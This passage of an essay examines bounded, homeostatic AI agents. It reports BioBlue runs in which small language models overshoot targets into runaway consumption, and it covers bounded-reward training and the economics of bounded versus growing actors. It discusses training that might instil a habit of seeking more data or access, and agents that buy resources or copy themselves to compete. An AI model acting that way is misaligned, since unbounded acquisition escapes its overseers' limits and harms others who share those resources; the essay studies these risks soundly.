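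The potato scenario produced no catastrophes. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much too early, which slowed the regrowth but never wiped out the crop. GPT-4o mini was too cautious. In one run, it let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation. The stock returned to 20 even after a harvest of 4, so the model could have taken 4 every time. It would have collected a third more food without the variation it had been instructed to avoid.

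### Did the models forget what "enough" means?

In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini kept A within 10 units of its target in every published step, while B climbed past 10,000. The model ate A whenever A was below target and at no other time. At step 99, for example, it ate 325 units of B. A then fell to 6 below its target, and at step 100 the model ate exactly 6 units of A and no B. It could evidently still read its levels and apply the idea of a target, but it applied that idea only to A.

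The models ate the large portions of B at the steps when A needed nothing and the right answer was to eat nothing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have difficulty waiting. They add that both models waited without trouble when they had only one target, so any such difficulty would have to come from combining two.

Another of their explanations is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions instead of responding to its situation. The published numbers support this well. Portions of 15, 20, 25 and 30 look like a sequence that the model is continuing. In the fourth scenario, GPT-4o mini split its ten units 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and finally 0 and 10, where it stayed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift began as a sensible correction. A was behind, so the model gave it a little more at each step. By step 7 the totals were almost equal, at 149 and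 151, but the model kept increasing A's share.

Copying can also lower consumption. In the run that went wrong at step 42, GPT-4o mini took 10 units of B at step 91, then 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 over the next seven steps. B was more than 200 units above its target the whole time, so the model had no reason in its situation to reduce consumption gradually.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also propose that the models fall back on maximising when uncertain, as if they had learned in training that more reward is always available. This fits the evidence less well. Food was unlimited, so a model maximising B could have asked for a million units at once. The rewards shown to the model also got worse as B rose. "Maximising" describes the shape of the curve, but it doesn't identify anything that the model was both aiming for and getting more of. The paper's current version presents the results as evidence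 about behaviour, not mechanisms.

Another hypothesis is that the failures come from how developers combine rewards in training. If a developer adds up scores for several qualities, a very high score on one can make up for a very low score on another. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants combined the two qualities linearly. Adding scores could explain why a model neglects one of two open-ended goals, but not why models fail with two independent targets. If the penalties are the squared deviations of A and B from their targets, the sum is smallest when both are on target, however the penalties are weighted. To fail there, the model would have to be mistaken about how an individual score depends on A or B.

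The last proposal is that long, repetitive runs shift a model's internal activity into an unusual state, loosely comparable to boredom or stress. Nobody has measured this in BioBlue.

### How far the results reach

Both models were small and inexpensive even when they came out in 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. There appear to be no published runs of BioBlue or the gridworlds on a 2026 frontier model. Pihlakas lists testing more language models as his next step.

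The instructions may have made the task harder by asking for bare numbers, which left the models no room to reason before answering. They also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", and each unit consumed earned a small positive reward on top of the penalty for missing the target. This reward resembles the bonus for tasty food in Keramati and Gutkin's model, and it could explain why a model settles slightly above its target. It can't explain an excess of 10,000 units, because the penalties outweigh the reward long before that point.

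Simple forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the conversation was still far shorter than the maximum the models could read. Pihlakas and colleagues cite similar evidence from Vending-Bench, a test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which language models run a simulated vending machine business. Even the better models failed in some runs, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's memory of the conversation filled up.

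But a long history can mislead a model that has all of it in context. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the BioBlue tasks didn't strictly require the history, and they included it mainly to expose this kind of weakness. A simple experiment would be to give the model only its current levels at each step. If the runaway consumption disappears, copying was probably the cause. If it persists, the model has a problem with the targets themselves.

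The claim that models usually don't recover also needs qualifying, because a model in these scenarios can't quickly get rid of an excess. The largest downward change in the published steps is 7 units, so a model with B at 10,978 above its target would have needed to eat nothing for more than 1,500 steps to return to it. Whether the model stops eating B would be a better sign of recovery, and in the published runs this happened only briefly.

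An operator could avoid the problem with a one-line program that compares each level with 100 and eats enough to make up any shortfall. Pihlakas and Kuriakose accept that such outside help might work, but they are more interested in why the models fail this way. The program protects a user whose target is a number that software can read. It helps less when the model itself has to judge what is enough, such as how much evidence to collect before answering a question.

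### Paying for more accuracy than the task needs

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of judgement with larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had to choose a setting for a physics simulation, such as how finely to divide space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate result, but halving the spacing can multiply the computation by four or eight. The model had to reach a stated level of accuracy with as little computation as possible, so any computation spent on exceeding that level was wasted.

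In one version of the test, a model could make up to ten attempts. After each attempt it received the accuracy of the result and the total computing used so far, and it could stop at any point. The models solved between 66 and 81 per cent of these tasks. On those they solved, they typically used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as a plain scan through the possible settings.

This excess could come from models continuing after they had a good enough answer, or from individual attempts that were finer than necessary. The second probably accounts for more of it. The scan used about 20 settings, twice as many as a model could try, and still took less computing. Cao and colleagues also describe a "conservative strategy", in which a model picks an unnecessarily fine grid to be safe and then makes only tiny adjustments. When the models had one attempt, their successful answers used roughly two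 to six times the computing of the best known setting.

In other cases the models skipped the intermediate grids to save computing and got results that were not accurate enough. Asking GPT-5 to reason for longer made no significant difference overall, so more room to reason might not have prevented the BioBlue failures. Cao and colleagues recommend letting the model call a scanning program instead of relying on its own judgement, which is much the same remedy as the one-line program for BioBlue.

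The accuracy requirement in SimulCost is a threshold, like a satisficer's, rather than a set point, because extra accuracy does no harm apart from the computing it uses. The agent with the water tank stopped taking gauge readings when another reading was no longer worth the effort. The language models had information about how much computing they had used, but they didn't weigh it very well against the accuracy requirement.

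### Training on bounded rewards

Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training language models on rewards that level off or decline. A developer could score each quality of an answer with a logarithm, a set point, or both, before adding the scores. They expect this to make balance the best strategy and so reduce the failures they found. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on set-point rewards and then tested whether it holds targets better.

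The proposal combines two ideas that an experiment would have to separate. The first limits how much the model can gain from any single quality of its answers, such as helpfulness. This reduces the incentive to sacrifice everything else for more helpfulness, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model to keep a level at 100. The second trains the model on tasks with targets, so that it practises stopping and waiting. That might well fix the failures on BioBlue, but the model might only learn to recognise BioBlue, so the test would need unfamiliar quantities, targets that change partway through and runs much longer than those in training.

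Some indirect evidence suggests that training could help. Pihlakas and colleagues cite work by Thomas Schmied and coauthors on the "knowing-doing gap", in which a language model fails to act on knowledge it has. Schmied's team narrowed the gap in simple gambling problems and noughts and crosses by using reinforcement learning on the model's own written reasoning. The BioBlue models seem to have a similar gap, since they usually handled the task correctly at first. But Schmied's team used ordinary rewards, and neither kind of game has a point at which winning more becomes harmful.

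No existing test lets a language model acquire anything beyond what it consumes or collects on the spot. Pihlakas plans two that would. In one, a monitored agent can take a better reward at another agent's expense. In the other, an agent can create helpers that either keep to the same limits as it does or maximise without limit, and it must learn to create only the first type.

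## Whether bounded agents can compete with open-ended ones

An agent that kept its regulated variables exactly at their targets could still lose out to agents with open-ended objectives in three separate ways. It might do worse at the task. It might do the task well, but developers and customers might prefer a rival that never stops working. Or it might keep its customers but still end up with a tiny share of the available resources because its rivals keep growing.

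### Performance on a task

Set points can help when a task has several parts and neglecting one of them ruins the rest. Suppose a delivery robot breaks down for good if its battery runs flat. If the robot is rewarded only for each parcel it delivers, it has to learn from occasional breakdowns that it should recharge. A robot with a set point for its charge gets feedback at every step, as Dulberg and colleagues' agents did for four needs at once. This advantage shrinks if the robot rewarded only for parcels can predict what a flat battery would do.

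Internal regulation might also help a system adapt when its surroundings change. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested this with a neural network that classified images of handwritten digits and regulated its own learning rate, which determines how much the network changes after each example. "Ingesting" a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raised it. After every 100 images, the program simulated training on those images twice, once at the current rate and once at the rate predicted to result from ingesting the latest digit. The network ingested the digit only if the new rate gave more accurate results.

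To simulate a changing world, the researchers repeatedly picked two digits and swapped their labels, so that an image of a 0 might now count as a "nine". Without swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was the most accurate, and the homeostatic network was slightly less accurate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or one every 100 images, the fixed network did little better than guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. When calm and turbulent periods alternated, the homeostatic network had the best average. But it kept its high learning rate after the turbulence ended, which may explain its relatively poor results in calm periods.

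The comparison favored the homeostatic network. The fixed network used the same learning rate in every condition, and a higher fixed rate might have performed much better under rapid change. The homeostatic network also took about three times as much computation to train, because of the two simulations. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two simple image datasets and did not compare their method with Adam, a standard technique for adjusting learning steps.

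They attribute the benefit to vulnerability, since a network that misreads a digit could damage its own ability to learn. In their published pseudocode, however, the program applies the effect that the network predicts, whatever the digit really is. A misread digit changes which adjustment is available but never causes an unexpected one. The learning rate also has no set point, and higher accuracy always counts as better. The experiment therefore supports letting a system tune its own settings, but it does not test satiation.

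### What stopping early costs

A bounded agent gives up further improvement once it reaches its target. Suppose two agents look for a battery design, and each design they try has a random quality between 0 and 100. The bounded agent stops at the first design that scores at least 80. On average, it needs five tries and its design scores 90. The open-ended agent makes 50 tries and keeps the best, which scores about 98 on average.

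The open-ended agent wins about nine times out of ten if only the better design sells. But if customers are happy with any design that scores above 80, the bounded agent can finish ten designs in the time its rival takes to finish one. A bounded agent therefore has an advantage when designs only need to meet a quality threshold, but is at a serious disadvantage when small differences in quality decide the outcome, as in a race for a patent. Its designer also has to know what the threshold is. If the target is 60 when customers want 80, many of its designs won't sell.

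A set point can have drawbacks even when the designer chooses it carefully. Language models trained on set-point rewards are rare, but in *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained one to control the length of its own reasoning. Each maths problem came with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.0003 points for every token above or below the requested length. A correct answer that missed the requested length by 1,000 tokens therefore earned 0.7 points.

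The model learned to hold the target length fairly well. The average length of its answers was within about 3 per cent of the request on maths problems, but the error rose to between 20 and 40 per cent on unfamiliar subjects. This is a narrower test than BioBlue because the model regulated only the length of a single answer.

The set point made the model about 1 per cent less accurate than a similar model without a length target, mostly on the hardest problems. It could also make the model waste tokens on easy problems, since finishing early brought a penalty. Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second version with a maximum length and a higher reward for shorter correct answers. This version matched the accuracy of the unconstrained model, often with far fewer tokens than the version with an exact target. It had some extra training, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a cap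 suits reasoning better than a set point does, since finishing early does no harm if the answer is correct.

### Bounded rewards in language-model training

Many language models that might compete with homeostatic agents already learn from bounded rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for one such method. A program checks each answer and gives a fixed reward only if the answer is correct. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the typical values as 1 for a correct answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one.

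*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the method in detail. No answer can earn more than 1 point. A maths answer earns 1 point if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. An answer to a request with several constraints earns 1 point only if it meets all of them. For ordinary conversation, another language model scores each answer between 0 and 1.

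This doesn't make the trained model a bounded agent, because its reward for the next answer doesn't depend on how many it has already given. The thousandth correct answer earns as much reward as the first, whereas a homeostatic agent that has just eaten gets less reward from another meal. To get the same effect, a developer could give a model several tasks at once and reward it less for further work on any task that is nearly finished.

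Even within one task, capping the reward isn't enough to make a model stop. Unless there is a penalty for length or computing, the model can always gain a little by checking again, just as the capped agent kept ordering spare paperclips. Some developers add such a penalty. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one that lowers a response's score for excessive length.

A different feature of this training looks more like satiation. Olmo 3 answers each problem several times, and what it learns from an answer depends on the answer's reward minus the group's average. If six out of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct answer counts as +0.25 and each wrong one as −0.75. If all eight are correct, every answer counts as zero and the model learns nothing from them. This stops only the learning, and the model will still solve that problem whenever someone asks.

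Developers then move on to harder problems. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, they removed problems it already solved more than five times out of eight. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that in one test, rewards barely improved until the developers removed problems that were too easy or too hard. The Olmo team also extended the training of its larger model from 750 steps to 2,300, and stopped because they ran out of computing power, before the model's performance had levelled off. Each answer had a maximum reward, but the developers set no level of performance that counted as good enough for the model.

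A trained model may also pursue something other than its reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever processes inside a model led to it, and that the model need not value the reward itself. If asking for more data or wider access often helped a model reach correct answers, training could strengthen a habit of asking for more, with no upper limit. Set-point rewards carry the same risk, since the simulated animals that kept collecting blue balls had learned to follow a colour.

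### What developers and customers choose

Buyers may see an agent that rests as a waste of money when there is more work to do. Suppose a delivery robot reaches its target of 50 parcels a day at two in the afternoon and stops, while a rival keeps going and can deliver 80. Most customers will buy the rival if 80 parcels are waiting, but it has no advantage if there are only 50.

A bounded agent could let demand set its target. A robot with a target rate equal to the day's orders would deliver 50 parcels on a quiet day and 80 on a busy one, then stop. Developers have tried something similar with reasoning length. INTELLECT-2's developers followed Aggarwal and Welleck's approach to let users choose how long the model thinks from a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes similar training with limits from 1,024 to 16,384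 tokens, which the model's developers wanted for practical use. The Olmo team also tried rewarding length control but found that it didn't improve performance on other tasks.

Customers don't always agree about how much effort is enough. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting of Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium. Anthropic says it did this because long delays made the program appear frozen for some users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, also said that users had complained that Claude used too many tokens per task (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), many users then objected to the lower default, although they could still choose high effort themselves.

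Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 because users preferred to start with more intelligence and turn the effort down for simple tasks. An effort setting is only loosely comparable to a set point, and Anthropic found two other faults in Claude Code around the same time, so not every complaint was about effort. Still, customers objected when the default was too low, and a developer who sold an agent that stopped early would probably face the same pressure.

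An owner with open-ended aims can also keep raising the target. If the delivery company finds more customers and raises its robot's target by 10 per cent a year, the target will be nearly 11 times as high after 25 years. Each day the robot has a bounded goal and stops after reaching it, but the goal has no long-term limit.

Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people set themselves financial goals that act as set points. Someone who wants $50,000 in savings may feel satisfied on reaching it, then decide a year later that they need $100,000.

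It still matters who raises the target. If a manager has to approve each increase, the manager can refuse one that would overload the roads or break the law. If a program automatically sets each year's target 10 per cent above the last, the robot and the program together pursue an open-ended objective, even though the robot alone does not.

### Two actors that start with 100

The third contest is over resources. Suppose two actors, such as companies or AI systems, each start with 100 units of resources. One stays at 100 units, while the other increases its resources by 10 per cent a year. After 25 years, the second has about 1,083 units, and the first has about 8 per cent of their combined resources.

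The result depends on the growing actor finding new resources every year, reinvesting everything it earns, and not becoming less efficient as it gets larger. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Growing actor after 25 years | Share held by the bounded actor |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 10% a year | 1,083 | 8% |
| It pays out 8 of every 10 units it earns | 164 | 38% |
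| Only 300 free units exist | 400 | 20% |
| Growth slows with size and would stop at 500 | 376 | 21% |

The bounded actor falls behind in every row, but by widely varying amounts. The example ignores the risks of expansion. Suppose we start with 100 actors of each type, and each growing actor has a 5 per cent chance every year of losing everything. After 25 years, about 28 growing actors will survive, and together they will hold about three times as much as all the bounded actors. If the annual risk is 10 per cent, about seven will survive, and together they will hold less than the bounded group. On average, growth of 10 per cent a year outweighs the risk only if the annual risk is below about 9 per cent.

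A small share isn't always a problem, since the bounded actor still has the 100 units it wanted, but it becomes one when the two actors compete directly. If both want the same site for a power plant and each will spend up to a tenth of its resources, the bounded actor can bid 10 units and its rival 108. If nobody enforces property rights, the larger actor may be able to take the site without bidding.

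The example also assumes that the bounded actor keeps to 100 units whatever its rival does. That is reasonable if its set point applies to its total holdings. But a homeostatic agent that regulates only its battery charge has no limit on its total holdings, and a rival that might buy up the local electricity supply threatens its future charge. If the agent plans far enough ahead, it has a reason to buy generators before the rival does. It can then keep up with the rival, but only by giving up the restraint that made bounded agents attractive to safety researchers.

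### Why animals still get full

Natural selection favours genes that leave more surviving copies, with no set point for the number of copies. Most animals nonetheless stop eating when they are full, so satiation must have been compatible with this very long and open-ended competition.

One reason is that excess harms the body. Extra fat, for example, can slow a small bird's escape from a hawk. Yoshida and colleagues cite an argument by Hulme and coauthors that the shape of the drive function fits curves of an animal's chance of survival. On this view, the set point is roughly the level at which the animal is most likely to survive, so eating past it is a mistake even for an animal whose genes compete without limit.

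Eating also takes time that the animal could spend looking for a mate or watching for predators. Surplus food may rot, and other animals may steal it. Where storage works well, natural selection has produced animals that gather far more than they can eat at once, like the hamsters that hoarded food after a fast without eating much more than usual.

Above all, an animal can turn surplus food into offspring. If a rabbit population doubles each generation, after ten generations it will be 1,024 times as large and will eat about 1,024 times as much, even though every rabbit stops eating when it is full. Satiation in each rabbit doesn't stop this growth, which continues until foxes, disease and food shortages end it.

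These reasons apply unevenly to machines. Overheating damages a motor, so a robot has good reason to regulate its temperature. Money doesn't rot or slow its owner down. Computer chips wear out and use electricity, but an owner with too many can rent out or sell the extras. A software agent with enough computing power can also run several copies of itself, so it needn't choose between gathering resources and doing something else, and making a copy takes far less time than raising young. The history of animals therefore gives some reason to think that agents with satiable bodies can survive in a competitive world, but much less reason to expect that they or their copies will stop acquiring resources.

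### Rules, liability and shared limits

Foxes and food shortages limit rabbits from outside, and the equivalent for AI systems would be limits that apply whatever an agent's objective is. A 50% tax on the growing actor's gains would leave it with 339 units after 25 years instead of 1,083, but it would still be growing. A 300-unit cap on holdings would stop its growth in the twelfth year and leave the bounded actor with a quarter of the total. Either measure needs an authority strong enough to enforce it against the largest actor, and enforcement becomes harder if the authority waits until that actor has most of the resources.

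Liability makes aggressive growth less profitable. Suppose a tactic earns an open-ended agent's owner 10 units but has a 1 per cent chance of causing 2,000 units of damage to other people. Without liability, the owner profits from the tactic. If the owner has to pay for all the damage, the expected payment is 20 units and the tactic isn't worth it. But an owner with only 500 units can't pay more than that, so the expected payment is 5 units and the tactic is still profitable. Insurance or a deposit would have to cover the rest of the damage. A bounded agent may gain little from such tactics once its needs are met, so strict liability could make it cheaper to own than an open-ended one.

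Competitors could also agree to limit themselves. Two companies might both be content with 100 units of resources but expand because each fears that the other will. An agreement not to expand can help if each can see what the other is doing. If one company secretly starts growing by 10 per cent a year and the other notices after one year, the honest company still has about 48 per cent of their combined resources. If it takes ten years to notice, its share falls to about 28 per cent. Shared limits depend heavily on monitoring, and they don't restrain companies outside the agreement.

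### Open-ended owners with bounded machines

Bounded agents might also spread because institutions with open-ended goals find them useful. A growing company has good reason to want machines that hold a set temperature, stay within a budget or make a fixed number of deliveries, because they are easier to plan around than machines that always try to get more.

The company can keep growing even if each of its agents stays at its set point. Suppose it owns one agent that holds exactly 100 units and earns 10 units a year, which it hands over to the company. Each time the company has saved 100 units, it sets up another identical agent. After 25 years it has 720 units, made up of seven agents and 20 units of savings. This is less than the 1,083 units of the actor that grows by itself, because the company's savings earn nothing until it has enough for another agent.

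A limit of 300 units on each agent would not affect this company. The limit would have to cover everything the owner controls. But people now decide whether to expand, and a court can order them to stop. No individual agent has a reason to resist that order for the sake of growth.

An institution made of bounded or self-regulating parts can still have harmful effects. Man and colleagues expect that networks like theirs could improve recommender systems, which choose what people see online, by following changes in each person's moods and tastes. They add that a person may want to "escape the algorithm" by trying something different, but the system may then adapt and draw them back in.
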